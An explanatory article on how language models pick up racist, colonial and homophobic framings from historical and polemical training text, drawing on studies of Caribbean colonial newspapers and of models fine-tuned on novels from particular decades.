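# Racist, colonial and homophobic framings that language models learn from historical and polemical texts

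## How old and polemical writing enters a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Chatbots and AI search tools run on very large language models, often called foundation models because companies adapt a single model to many uses. These models learn language, and most of their information about the world, from enormous collections of writing. Some of the writers in those collections deliberately defended slavery, colonial rule, the ranking of races or the punishment of homosexuality. Researchers have found traces of such arguments in training text, in models built from it, and in the answers that users receive. It is usually harder to show that a particular old text caused a particular answer.

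### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build a language model in stages, of which the first and longest is pretraining. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as training a model to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. It then receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token the author actually wrote. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, then moves on to the next token. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on about 140 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Their model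 is small by current standards.

The training penalty does not distinguish fact from opinion. Suppose a school geography book from 1890 gives the height of Kilimanjaro in one sentence and calls the people who live below it idle in another. The height and the word "idle" are both tokens to predict, and a model that expects "idle" is penalized less than one that does not. To predict such a book well, the model has to capture the patterns its author relied on, such as which people act and which are acted upon, whose customs need explaining, and what a "native" is likely to be doing by the end of the sentence. Writers rarely state their assumptions outright, but the assumptions affect their word choices over hundreds of pages, and pretraining teaches the model to predict those choices.

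A model trained on these framings will not necessarily repeat them to everyone, because the probabilities it assigns to the next word depend on the text that came before. A model trained on both a planter's pamphlet and an abolitionist's reply lowers its training penalty by continuing each in its own manner, and a modern question about soil may bring up neither. Training on a framing enables the model to reproduce it, but how often it does so depends on the prompt, the rest of the data and what the developers do next.

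Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue documents. Given a question, it may add five more, as if completing an exam paper. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it further on example instructions with good answers (instruction tuning), then usually reward it for answers that human raters or other models prefer. Even a small amount of this training can have a large effect. Luo and colleagues asked their base model about 576 events from before its cut-off date, and it recalled 6.1% of them under lenient marking. After tuning on roughly a thousand example exchanges, it recalled 20.5%. A thousand exchanges can hardly have taught it that much history. Most of the knowledge must already have been in its parameters, and the tuning helped the model recall it.

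Post-training can make an assistant decline a racist argument while the material for that argument stays in the parameters. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, noted that users could easily get round the safeguards of even the leading models. A polite answer from an assistant is therefore weak evidence about the base model.

### Where the old text comes from

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, which includes recent polemic, quotations from older polemic, and many old books that volunteers have put online. But most web text is under copyright, and rights holders have sued. Researchers who want training data that anyone may lawfully share have turned instead to libraries, where most of the text that can be shared is old.

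*Lifecycle of Copyright* (Tucker, 2025) explains that works published in 1930 entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2026. Anything published there before 1931 is now free to copy, and another year of works is added each January. That includes the arguments of the nineteenth century, but most of the historians, anthropologists and psychiatrists who rebutted them wrote after 1930, so their books remain in copyright unless they chose an open licence.

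Three large collections show how much old text is available. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) released 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, or 242 billion tokens. Software had converted the page scans to text through optical character recognition (OCR). About a third of the wider scanned collection has no usable date, but nearly nine in ten of the dated volumes are from 1820 to 1920. More than a third of the whole collection, 393,878 volumes, dates from 1880 to 1910, when European states divided most of Africa among themselves.

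*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens. Of these, 886 billion come from heritage institutions' books and newspapers, much of this material from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. American newspapers supply 199 billion tokens. The compilers warned that models trained on such text would reproduce harmful language, and they built a filter for it. The Common Pile draws on 30 sources, including the volunteer-run library Project Gutenberg, more than 130,000 books from before 1929, another 130,000 from the Library of Congress, and US court decisions going back 365 years, a period that covers most of the legal history of American slavery.

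According to Langlais and colleagues, the publicly documented large models of 2025 trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. The entire Harvard release, read once, would make up between 0.7% and 1.7% of that total. Ordinary web crawling adds little of the same material. When Langlais and colleagues compared their collection with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, a widely used web dataset, fewer than 2% of pages overlapped. Old text is probably a small part of a commercial assistant's training data, though it dominates in a period model, meaning one trained only on writing from before a stated date, such as the 1913 model. Outsiders can rarely check what a commercial assistant was trained on because developers seldom disclose it, as Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*.

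### Who wrote it, and who did not

English, German and French make up about three quarters of the tokens in the Harvard collection. Langlais and colleagues say they took heritage material only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, although their list includes 12.6 billion tokens of newspapers, in English and Māori, from the National Library of New Zealand. These collections are mostly in the languages of the imperial powers and come mostly from those powers' libraries. A Victorian book about India or the Congo in such a library is more likely to be by an official, a missionary or a traveller than by someone who lived under colonial rule.

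Laws were a major reason that so few people published replies to racist, colonial and homophobic writing in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In 1740 South Carolina made it an offence to teach enslaved people to write, and several slave states later banned teaching them to read too. The Vernacular Press Act of 1878 let British officials in India seize the presses of newspapers in Indian languages, but exempted English-language papers. In 1898 the London authorities prosecuted George Bedborough for selling *Sexual Inversion*, in which the physician Havelock Ellis argued against treating homosexuality as a crime. Some replies were published and are now in the public domain, including Frederick Douglass's autobiographies and Dadabhai Naoroji's attack on the economics of British rule in India, but there is far less text of this kind, so it has less weight in pretraining.

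Librarians then chose what to keep and how to describe it. The notice accompanying the Harvard release acknowledges that collecting is "not always neutral". It warns that readers will encounter racism and colonial attitudes, among other things, and that the volumes were not assembled to give a balanced view of any subject. The compilers left the text in its original form, as historians would want. But the warning is in the documentation, so it is missing from the training data if a model is trained only on the volumes.

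### What the arguments look like

A racist rationalisation is an argument or supposed fact that someone offers to justify treating a racial group as inferior. Two kinds matter most here, along with a body of writing that contains similar arguments against homosexuality.

The *civilising mission* is the idea that conquest benefits the conquered. In 1835 Thomas Babington Macaulay, then a member of the council that governed British India, wrote a memorandum arguing that Indians should be educated in English. He wrote that one shelf of a good European library was worth all the literature of India and Arabia, but admitted in the same document that he could read neither Sanskrit nor Arabic.

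Race science presents racial hierarchy as biological fact. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. He recommended whipping as one way to prevent it. His diagnosis treated the wish for freedom as an illness and presented the slaveholder as a caregiver.

Writing on homosexuality as a crime or disease came from lawyers and doctors, who sometimes disagreed. A British statute of 1885 punished "gross indecency" between men with up to two years in prison. The following year the psychiatrist Richard von Krafft-Ebing published *Psychopathia Sexualis*, a book of case histories that treated same-sex desire as a sign of inherited degeneration. Reformers sometimes used the medical view to argue against prison, though it still treated the people concerned as patients.

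None of these texts depends on slurs. They are written in the sober prose of a government minute, a medical report and a statute, which makes them hard to catch by searching for offensive words. That prose may even make them more likely to be chosen as training material. Kandpal and colleagues recommend books because they offer "carefully edited, long-form prose", a description that also fits Macaulay's writing. In the Harvard collection, such texts would probably be among the 139,212 volumes that a classifier assigned to law, the 34,571 it assigned to medicine and the 25,386 it assigned to a group covering geography, anthropology and recreation. Most of those books surely have nothing to do with race or sexuality, and the labels identify only a book's subject, so they can't show how many volumes argue for a position.

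The word "drapetomania" appears both in Cartwright's report and in modern histories that cite it as an example of medical racism. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to describe the difference, drawing on the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between an utterance's words, its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, its purpose is to make a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. A historian who quotes Cartwright repeats his words for a different purpose. Arnett and colleagues built a similar distinction into a four-point scale for grading old documents. A text that mentions a stereotype objectively, without promoting it, scores 0, while one that promotes hatred or describes the stereotype persuasively scores 3.

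Pretraining has no such scale. The model predicts Cartwright's sentence token by token wherever it appears, and the historian's purpose is visible only in the surrounding text, in cues such as "claimed", "pseudoscience", a date or a pair of quotation marks. A model can learn from these cues, and probably does, but they are easily lost. OCR drops punctuation, and training cuts long books into pieces, which can separate a quotation from the commentary on it. Plenty of writing also falls between advocacy and study, such as a novel in which an unpleasant character expresses the view, or a newspaper that prints a speech in full without comment.

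### Two kinds of harm

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished two kinds of harm, and researchers on bias in AI still use the distinction. An *allocational harm* occurs when a system gives a group less of some good, such as jobs, credit or medical care. A *representational harm* lies in how a system portrays people. Most later work repeats a definition by the language-technology researcher Su Lin Blodgett, in which such harm arises when a system portrays certain groups less favourably than the rest, demeans them, or ignores the fact that they exist.

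Corvi and colleagues define three things a system can do and illustrate them with sentences from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset of hostile remarks. *Stereotyping* treats the members of a group as alike, sets them apart from others, and makes some trait a mark of belonging ("Gay men are not very masculine"). The sentence is a stereotype even if the trait is flattering. *Demeaning* disempowers a group by setting it apart without making any trait a test of membership, as in a remark that bisexual people are "messed up". Macaulay's claim that a single shelf of a good European library was worth the whole native literature of India and Arabia is also demeaning. *Erasure* makes a social order look simpler than it is, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

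A single claim can cause both kinds of harm. If an assistant tells a medical student that Black patients feel less pain, the statement demeans Black people whether or not anyone acts on it. If the student later prescribes Black patients less pain relief because of this, the harm is also allocational.

Corvi and colleagues treat a representational harm as an effect in the world, the cementing of a harmful social hierarchy, that occurs the moment a system produces its output. This is a strong claim, because the effect of one answer to one reader would be too small to detect, whereas a refused loan is easy to count. The claim is more plausible for a system that gives the same slanted answer to millions of people. In practice, researchers nearly always measure the outputs and infer the harm, and they disagree about whether their tests measure even the outputs well.

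### Three questions about cause

For each case in the sections that follow, it helps to ask what the researchers actually had in front of them:

- Did they examine the old or polemical text itself?
- Did they examine a model whose training text they knew?
- Or did they examine only outputs that resemble old text?

A study of the text can show whether a framing is present, how common it is and how it changed over time, but not whether a model learned it or whether an assistant still repeats it after post-training.

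Studies of models trained on known text come closer to establishing cause, especially when researchers train two models that differ only in their data. Kandpal and colleagues used this design to compare how datasets affect scores on knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets, so they could attribute differences in the scores mainly to the text. Running the same experiment with and without colonial handbooks in the training data would help researchers learn a great deal about where colonial framings come from. However, it is expensive to do this with models the size of a commercial assistant, and a small model may not behave like a large one.

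Outputs alone are the weakest evidence about cause, because many different histories can lead to the same sentence. An assistant asked about British rule in India might reply that it brought railways, the rule of law and national unity. Handbooks of the 1890s are full of this claim, but the resemblance doesn't show that the model learned it from them. The claim also appears in recent newspaper columns, exam revision guides, and critical histories, which have to state it before they attack it. Post-training might be responsible, if raters preferred answers that found something good to say on each side, or the question might have asked for benefits. If the assistant is a search tool, it may have copied the sentence from a web page it had just looked up, in which case the training data need not have played any part.

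Finding out whether a demeaning answer comes from old books or recent web pages would require tracing it back to the documents that shaped it. Kandpal and colleagues say such tracing is still an active area of research, and it requires access to training data, which Harvey and colleagues observe that outsiders seldom get. Only studies of outputs record what users are told, and an answer can demean people whatever its source. But the source matters when someone tries to fix the problem, because removing Victorian books from the training data would do nothing about a sentence that came from a recent web page.

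## Colonial newspapers from the Caribbean: measuring bias in the text itself

Researchers can measure the framings in old text directly, before any language model trains on it. Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues did this in *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (2023), using newspapers from the Caribbean colonies of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Their early study of sources covers what editors and advertisers printed, and they did not test any chatbots. Other researchers have looked for such patterns in models trained on dated novels.

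The study sorted people in the newspapers by race, by gender and by both together. In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that studying racism and sexism separately misses much of what happens to Black women, an idea known as intersectionality. If she is right, the words printed about Black women should differ from what the separate effects of race and gender would predict when added together. As far as Borenstein and colleagues knew, nobody had examined historical text in this way.

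### The newspapers

The corpus contains 13,148 scanned issues, with about 5.9 million English sentences. A database of Caribbean newspapers supplied 7,487 of the issues, and the Danish Royal Library, which holds papers from St Croix, then a Danish colony, supplied 5,661. The Danish issues are short, so they make up 43% of the issues but only 11% of the sentences. Jamaica, Britain's largest slave colony, supplies just 678 issues. Part of the imbalance exists because the Danish government paid to digitise newspapers from its former colonies.

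Advertisements fill much of the newspapers, and the people who could afford to place them were mostly wealthy white men. One sample sentence from the study offers a "strong active" young woman of about 24 for sale and says she can cook and wash. Another seeks an elderly woman named Louisa, who had been gone for more than 16 months. Many of the adjectives for enslaved people therefore come from people who were trying to sell or recapture them.

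To follow changes over time, the researchers split the corpus into three periods: 1751–1790, a time of wars and slave rebellions; 1791–1825, a time of revolutions; and 1826–1876, when slavery ended in the British and Danish colonies. The last period contains over half the issues and unfortunately groups newspapers from before and after emancipation together.

### What scanning did to the words

The researchers ran the scans through Tesseract, a popular OCR program. Printers of the time often used a long s that looks like an f, so "house" became "houfe" in the output. A second program fixed simple errors by rule, but the researchers' list of 110 frequent misspellings includes "fold" for "sold". That error matters because the corpus is full of sale notices.

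Errors like this split one word into several spellings, so the word looks rarer than it is. If the errors are spread evenly across the newspaper, they mostly weaken the evidence. But if small-print notices scan worse than editorials, the errors weaken the evidence about enslaved people most.

Mixed-up columns can do more damage, because they create associations that no writer made. In the study's sample sentence for "sick", the software merged a notice about an estate, a story about a fleeing couple and what looks like a concert programme. A program that counts neighbouring words treats all three as one passage.

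Beyene and Dancy (2026), in *A Survey of OCR Evaluation Methods and Metrics*, argue that the usual accuracy scores make it hard to tell a misread character from a misread column. They also found that developers rarely include Black newspapers in OCR training and test data. They cite an average error rate of 18% in the Library of Congress's earlier scans of African American newspapers. The Library began reprocessing its early scans in 2025. Some of the already scarce printed replies to racist writing may therefore reach a dataset with more errors than the writing they answered. Makers of period models also face OCR errors.

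### Counting adjectives

The study's simpler method is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, w) = log [ p(a, w) / (p(a) × p(w)) ]

Here *a* is a group, such as women, *w* is an adjective, and each *p* is a probability estimated by counting. If the adjective describes women exactly as often as expected by chance, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0. A positive PMI means the pair occurs more often than that.

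To get the counts, the researchers ran a program that finds mentions of people and links those that refer to the same person, so that "Louisa", "the woman" and "she" become one entry. They assigned each entry to groups by keyword and collected the adjectives attached to it. For each adjective, they subtracted the PMI for men from the PMI for women, and the PMI for white people from the PMI for non-white people. This gave every adjective a position on a gender scale and a race scale.

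Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, show that such a difference is the logarithm of a ratio, the word's probability of appearing near one group's words divided by its probability of appearing near the other's. In their Wikipedia sample, "nurse" scored 1.316 for women over men, which means it was about 3.7 times (e^1.316) as likely to appear near female words as near male ones.

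In the Caribbean newspapers, conventional gender stereotypes appeared only for white people. White men were described as "brave" and "ingenious", and white women as "pretty" and "beautiful", but also as "murdered". The adjectives for non-white men included "active" and "tall", while "elderly" was strongly associated with non-white women. Over the three periods, "free" became more associated with men, and "poor" with women and non-white people. The researchers suggest that "poor" may have shifted in meaning from poverty to pity.

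They also scored the adjectives with a modern dictionary that rates words for pleasantness and dominance (how powerful a word sounds). Adjectives for women and for non-white people scored lower on dominance than those for men and for white people. These scores rose over time but stayed below those for white men. On pleasantness, adjectives for non-white women scored highest of the four groups and those for non-white men lowest.

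The groups behind these results differ greatly in size. The program found 601,468 people but labelled only 8,525 of them as non-white, although people of African descent were the majority on most of these islands. Only 1,548 of the 8,525 were women. The imbalance comes partly from the newspapers and partly from the keywords. Newspapers seldom described anyone as white, so the researchers counted people as white unless they matched a list of words such as "negro", "mulatto" and "african". The list omits "slave" and the British spelling "coloured", but includes "creole", which at the time could mean anyone born in the islands.

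One of the researchers checked 56 entries by hand and found the label "white" wrong in 18% of cases. The sample is too small to estimate the error rate precisely, but if 18% is even roughly right, the entries wrongly labelled white far outnumber the entire non-white group. Counting enslaved people as white would make the two groups look more alike than they were, so the study may understate the racial contrast.

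Small groups also make the measured ratio for an individual adjective uncertain. Suppose, with invented counts, that an adjective describes non-white women 5 times and white women 50 times. Valentini and colleagues' approximation gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(1/5 + 1/50), or about 0.92, on the logarithm of the ratio, so the true ratio could be up to about 2.5 times larger or smaller than the measured one. Borenstein and colleagues plotted each adjective as a single point, without a margin.

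Repetition is another problem, because the same advertisement could run for months. Park and Cordell (2025), in *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language*, studied the words "slave" and "servant" in American newspapers and kept only the first copy of each reprinted passage, which removed more than 36,000 snippets. Borenstein and colleagues describe no such step, so a single slaveholder who kept running the same advertisement could have considerably influenced their counts.

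### Comparing word embeddings

The study's other method uses word embeddings. A program gives each word a list of 100 numbers and adjusts the lists until words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity. It is 1 if the lists point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated.

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used such comparisons to reproduce biases that psychologists had measured in people. Their word embedding association test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of group words, A and B. For each target word *w*, the researcher computes how much closer it is to one group than to the other:

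s(w) = average cosine of *w* with the words in A − average cosine of *w* with the words in B

The effect size *d* then compares the two target lists:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

In this example, which uses invented cosines, X is about family, Y is about careers, A is a list of female words and B is a list of male words.

| Target word | Average cosine with female words | Average cosine with male words | s |
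|---|---|---|---|
| mother (X) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| cousin (X) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| manager (Y) | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| company (Y) | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The family words average 0.15 and the career words −0.10, a gap of 0.25. The four values of s have a standard deviation of about 0.135 (dividing by four, not three), so *d* is about 1.86. With two lists of equal length the maximum *d* is 2, so this is a very strong association of women with family. However, because the gap is divided by the standard deviation, *d* doesn't show how big the gap was. If every value of s were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.86.

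To measure racial bias, researchers usually fill the group lists with names typical of each group. Borenstein and colleagues could not, because the newspapers seldom named non-white people and they knew of no list of common non-white names from the period. They used the names of African, Caribbean and European countries instead. This is a weak substitute, since a report from Jamaica may well be about its white governor. Some of the names are also ambiguous. "Guinea", on the African list, was also a British gold coin, and "Georgia", on the European list, would usually have meant the American colony or state.

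### Stable or faithful to the text

Embedding programs start from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give somewhat different results, and the differences tend to be larger when there is little text. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, puts the newspaper corpus at roughly 200 million words, compared with 100 billion for a well-known set of Google embeddings.

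The researchers therefore tested eight set-ups in two ways. To measure stability, they trained each set-up five times and compared each word's 20 nearest neighbours across runs, dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct ones. To measure how well each set-up handled the damaged text, they checked how often a misspelling such as "houfe" had the correct word among its five nearest neighbours.

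Splitting words into fragments gave the more stable embeddings, with stability scores of up to 0.66, but matched misspellings to the right word only 37% to 41% of the time. Keeping words whole raised the best result to 64%, though stability could then fall as low as 0.55. Whole-word set-ups that ignored words with fewer than 100 occurrences were more stable, but they discarded many of the misspellings.

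The researchers chose to use whole words with at least 20 occurrences, a set-up that scored 0.59 for stability and 64% for fit. For a typical word, a score of 0.59 means about 15 of the 20 neighbours are the same in any two runs, compared with about 16 for the most stable set-up. Losing one neighbour seems worthwhile to recognise far more of the misspellings. Still, a method can give consistent results that are wrong, and neither test checks whether the bias scores are correct.

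The association test linked manual labour with women in these embeddings, but with men in embeddings trained on modern news. Borenstein and colleagues suggest that this is because people at the time seldom recognised women's intellectual and administrative work. The sale notices point to another explanation, which is that enslaved women did a great deal of manual work and owners described that work when advertising them. The score is also somewhat inflated because "maid" is on both the list of female words and the list of manual occupations, and a word's cosine similarity with itself is 1.

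In the newspaper embeddings, Caribbean country names were more strongly linked with careers, as opposed to family, than in the modern embeddings. The researchers guess that the newspapers identified local people by occupation and mentioned Europeans as their relatives. The associations of gender with family and career grew stronger over the three periods, as did those of Caribbean versus European countries.

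The link between Caribbean countries and manual labour appeared mainly in the earlier periods. Borenstein and colleagues connect it with white migrants who arrived from 1750 onwards. But enslaved people did most of the manual work on the islands, and the test cannot show whose labour the newspapers were describing.

### Fact or contempt

An association can reflect a writer's prejudice or a fact about the society. The association between "free" and Black people, for example, reflects the law of slavery. A newspaper in a slave colony had little reason to call a white person free, so the word would be associated with Black people even if every writer respected them. The study's sample sentence for the word is about Josephine, a free Black girl whom the police detained "as being diseased".

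Pleasant words are just as hard to interpret. Non-white women scored highest on pleasantness, and Borenstein and colleagues suspect this is because advertisers who were selling them or hiring them out used agreeableness as a selling point. If so, the high score reflects some of the most brutal transactions in the corpus, not esteem for the women.

Outside data can help measure bias in a text. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) compared the gender associations of occupations with the share of women in them, according to the US census. The two were clearly related. But when they added modern people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was, the ratings still predicted the associations and the census shares no longer did so reliably. The embeddings seem to have reflected the stereotype more closely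 than the workforce. We can't survey newspaper readers from 1790, but some colonial registers of enslaved people list occupations, which might allow a similar comparison.

Another approach is to compare writers who disagreed about slavery, as Park and Cordell did with four pro-slavery and three anti-slavery newspapers from 1850 to 1865. Both sides used "slave" with words about law and economics. But the Southern papers used "servant" with "linen", "apron" and "cook", while the Northern papers used it with "Christ" and "faithful". Park and Cordell read the Southern usage as a euphemism that made slavery sound like domestic life. Comparing the two sides gives better evidence of attitude than one score for all the papers pooled together, although Northern papers also used "servant" for paid staff, so the two sides were not always describing the same people.

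Part of a bias score may reflect word frequency rather than fact or attitude. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, shuffled every word of Wikipedia at random, which destroys all associations. A similar embedding measure still showed gender bias, because it was responding to how common the words were. They expect the same problem wherever the group words differ in frequency, and in the Caribbean corpus men outnumber women almost five to one. PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency. A researcher can also look up the sentences behind a PMI count, whereas an embedding can link two words that never appear together.

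Neither method identifies who is speaking. An adjective in a slaveholder's notice counts the same as one in an abolitionist's letter, and a phrase counts in full even if an editor quotes it to attack it.

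## Novels and news by date: what training on dated text does to a model

Researchers can test whether a model picks up the associations in dated text by training it on writing from a known period and then examining its answers. Two studies from 2025 did this, one with bestselling novels and the other with *New York Times* articles. Both used mainstream writing from 1950 or later, so they test whether a model absorbs the habits of a period, but not how openly racist or homophobic polemic would affect it.

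### Seven decades of bestsellers

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 novels from American bestseller lists for *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, with 64 to 97 novels for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. The 1950s group includes *The Catcher in the Rye*, and the 1960s group includes *Valley of the Dolls*. Most of the novelists were white, Christian and, as far as the researchers could tell, heterosexual.

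The researchers fine-tuned three existing assistants, Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of text. They fine-tuned each assistant separately on each decade's novels, which produced 21 models. The training task was to complete passages from the books. In the paper's example, the model gets the start of the sentence in *Lord of the Flies* in which Ralph weeps for the end of innocence, and has to supply the rest as William Golding wrote it.

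To look for bias, the researchers wrote 21 unfinished sentences about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. One begins "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Another says that a female friend has just got engaged and stops before saying to whom. A third stops just before naming the religion of a person accused of defacing a public monument. Each model completed every sentence 50 times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers by the group they mentioned. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 46. Many answers fitted no group, such as "Martian", which the Gemini version trained on 1950s novels once gave as the race of a mass-shooting suspect.

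### How firm the trends are

The best-known results come from Llama, with each topic represented by a single sentence. The share of answers in which a woman was engaged to another woman rose from 0% in the 1980s version to 10% in the 2000s version. The share naming Islam as the religion of the person who defaced the monument rose from 26% in the 1990s version to 38% in the 2000s version, which the researchers link to attitudes after the attacks of September 2001. In later versions, chief executives were more often women and mathematicians were less often Black.

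Madhusudan and colleagues write that these trends are consistent across all three models. Their full results are more mixed:

| Answer | Decades compared | Llama | Gemini | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO is a man | 1950s to 2010s | 60% to 42% | 60% to 42% | 70% to 46% |
| The CEO is a woman | 1950s to 2010s | 8% to 22% | 20% to 22% | 14% to 30% |
| A woman is engaged to a woman | 1980s to 2000s | 0% to 10% | 6% to 4% | 4% to 24% |
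| The mathematician is Black | 1950s to 2010s | 28% to 6% | 20% to 34% | 14% to 10% |
| Islam is the religion of the person who defaced the monument | 1990s to 2000s | 26% to 38% | 20% to 24% | 44% to 36% |

With 50 answers per sentence, each answer counts for two percentage points, so Llama's rise from 0% to 10% is a rise from no answers to five. The paper's significance tests compare groups within a sentence, such as men with women, and not one decade with another, so they don't cover this rise.

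The rise in same-sex couples nevertheless looks real. The researchers also used a version of the engagement sentence about a man. Across both versions and all three models, 9 out of 300 answers for the 1980s gave a same-sex engagement, compared with 34 for the 2000s and 55 for the 2010s. These totals are much better evidence than the Llama figure alone. They measure how often gay and lesbian couples appear, so they are evidence about erasure but show little about hostility. Researchers have written separate tests for homophobic stereotypes.

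The result on Islam is weaker. The 12-point difference between 26% and 38% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and Llama's 1980s version had already named Islam in 36% of its answers, one answer fewer than the 2000s version. Over the same two decades, Llama also became more likely to name Islam as the religion of volunteers who hand out food to the needy, from 10% to 22%. So the novels may have made Islam a more frequent answer for good and bad deeds alike. A sentence about credit-card fraud better supports the researchers' reading. The share of answers naming Islam rose from 42% to 72% in Llama and from 38% to 54% in Mixtral, then fell in the 2010s versions. In Gemini it never went above 4%.

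The choice of sentence often mattered more than the decade. When a coworker in the sentence introduced a "partner" at an office party, Llama described a same-sex couple in 60% to 76% of its answers for every decade, including the 1950s. It is very unlikely to have learned this from 1950s bestsellers. More likely, recent writers often use "partner" for same-sex couples, and Llama had learned this before it saw any of the novels.

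The sentence about the mathematician has a similar problem. Llama's 1950s version described the mathematician as Black more often than white, 28% against 20%, but it is hard to believe that 1950s fiction had more Black mathematicians than white ones. To complete the sentence, the model has to give the race of someone in a science journal, and writers tend to mention race when they think it unusual. Similarly, the Caribbean newspapers seldom described anyone as white.

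### Whether the books were the cause

Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the books' content rather than the models' architecture (their internal design) or earlier training. The best evidence for this is that the seven versions of Llama started out identical and were then trained on different novels, so any difference between them must come from the novels or from chance.

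In the first of several added checks, the researchers counted how many of the people, places and organisations in the models' answers also appeared in the 1950s novels. Fine-tuning raised the share from 0.4% to 23% in Llama, and from between 1% and 2% to around 20% in the other two models. Fine-tuning clearly changed the models, but this is a loose test of whether they had learned what was particular to the 1950s, because names like John and New York are common in novels of any decade and half of the sentences used for the check came from the 1950s books.

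The models may already have seen many of the novels in earlier training. Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books that developers have used for pretraining, contains 59% of the 1950s titles and 92% of those from the 1990s. To check whether this mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Gemini once on novels from Books3 and once on novels missing from it. The share of matching names was almost the same, about 21% and 22%, so Gemini learned names equally well from both sets. The comparison did not cover its answers about social groups.

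To rule out architecture as the cause, the researchers compared the three models after fine-tuning. Averaged over all decades, the nurse was a woman in 73% of Gemini's answers, 69% of Llama's and 72% of Mixtral's. The researchers take this agreement as a sign that the books were responsible. But most large models learn from similar web text, so they might have agreed about nurses without being trained on the novels. The disagreements are more informative. On average, Llama named Islam in the credit-card sentence in 32% of its answers, Mixtral in 31% and Gemini in 2%. All three were trained on the same books, so the gap must come from the models themselves or from the way the researchers trained and questioned them.

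Earlier training left other traces. Gemini's 1980s version described a group of men as having a "sassy 90s vibe". The word "CEO" was too rare in the 1950s novels for the researchers to measure its associations with word embeddings. The fine-tuned models could still answer, which the researchers count as an advantage of their method. But if the novels contain so little about CEOs, a model has to combine what they imply about bosses with what it had already learned from modern text, and the study can't show how much each contributed to the answer.

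Chance is also hard to rule out, because the researchers describe only one round of fine-tuning for each model and decade. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in pretraining. Their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points, although their overall bias scores varied by only 4. Fine-tuning probably adds less randomness than pretraining. A simple check would be to sort the 593 novels into seven random groups instead of seven decades, fine-tune on each group, and see how much the answers differed.

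### How deep fine-tuning goes

Other experiments suggest that pretraining has the larger influence on a model's biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two instruction datasets, running each combination three times with different random seeds. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number in the question. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Most of these biases are unrelated to race or sexuality, though the list includes stereotyping.

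Yahia and colleagues measured social stereotypes with pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and one calling it full of diligent people, and recorded which sentence in each pair a model gave the higher probability. In one small model, the preference for stereotypes grew fastest in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training. The preference was stronger for stereotypes whose words occurred together more often in the pretraining text, as measured by PMI, the statistic Borenstein and colleagues used on the Caribbean newspapers.

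Both results are compatible with the novels study, because ordinary post-training data differs from 1950s bestsellers, and fine-tuning can change particular answers while leaving most of what the model learned earlier in place. But the results make it unlikely that a few dozen novels could replace what a model has learned about society, and they don't show what the same novels would do as a tiny part of a full pretraining mix.

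Fine-tuning seems to change style more easily than outlook. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned a small version of GPT-4o on answers taken from books of 1905 to 1914. They chose topics on which attitudes have changed, including descriptions of places outside Europe, in which writers of the time often generalised about race. For each question, experts tried to pick the answer from a real book out of four options. They chose correctly 56% of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. In an earlier round, the raters found it hard to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to seem written in 1914.

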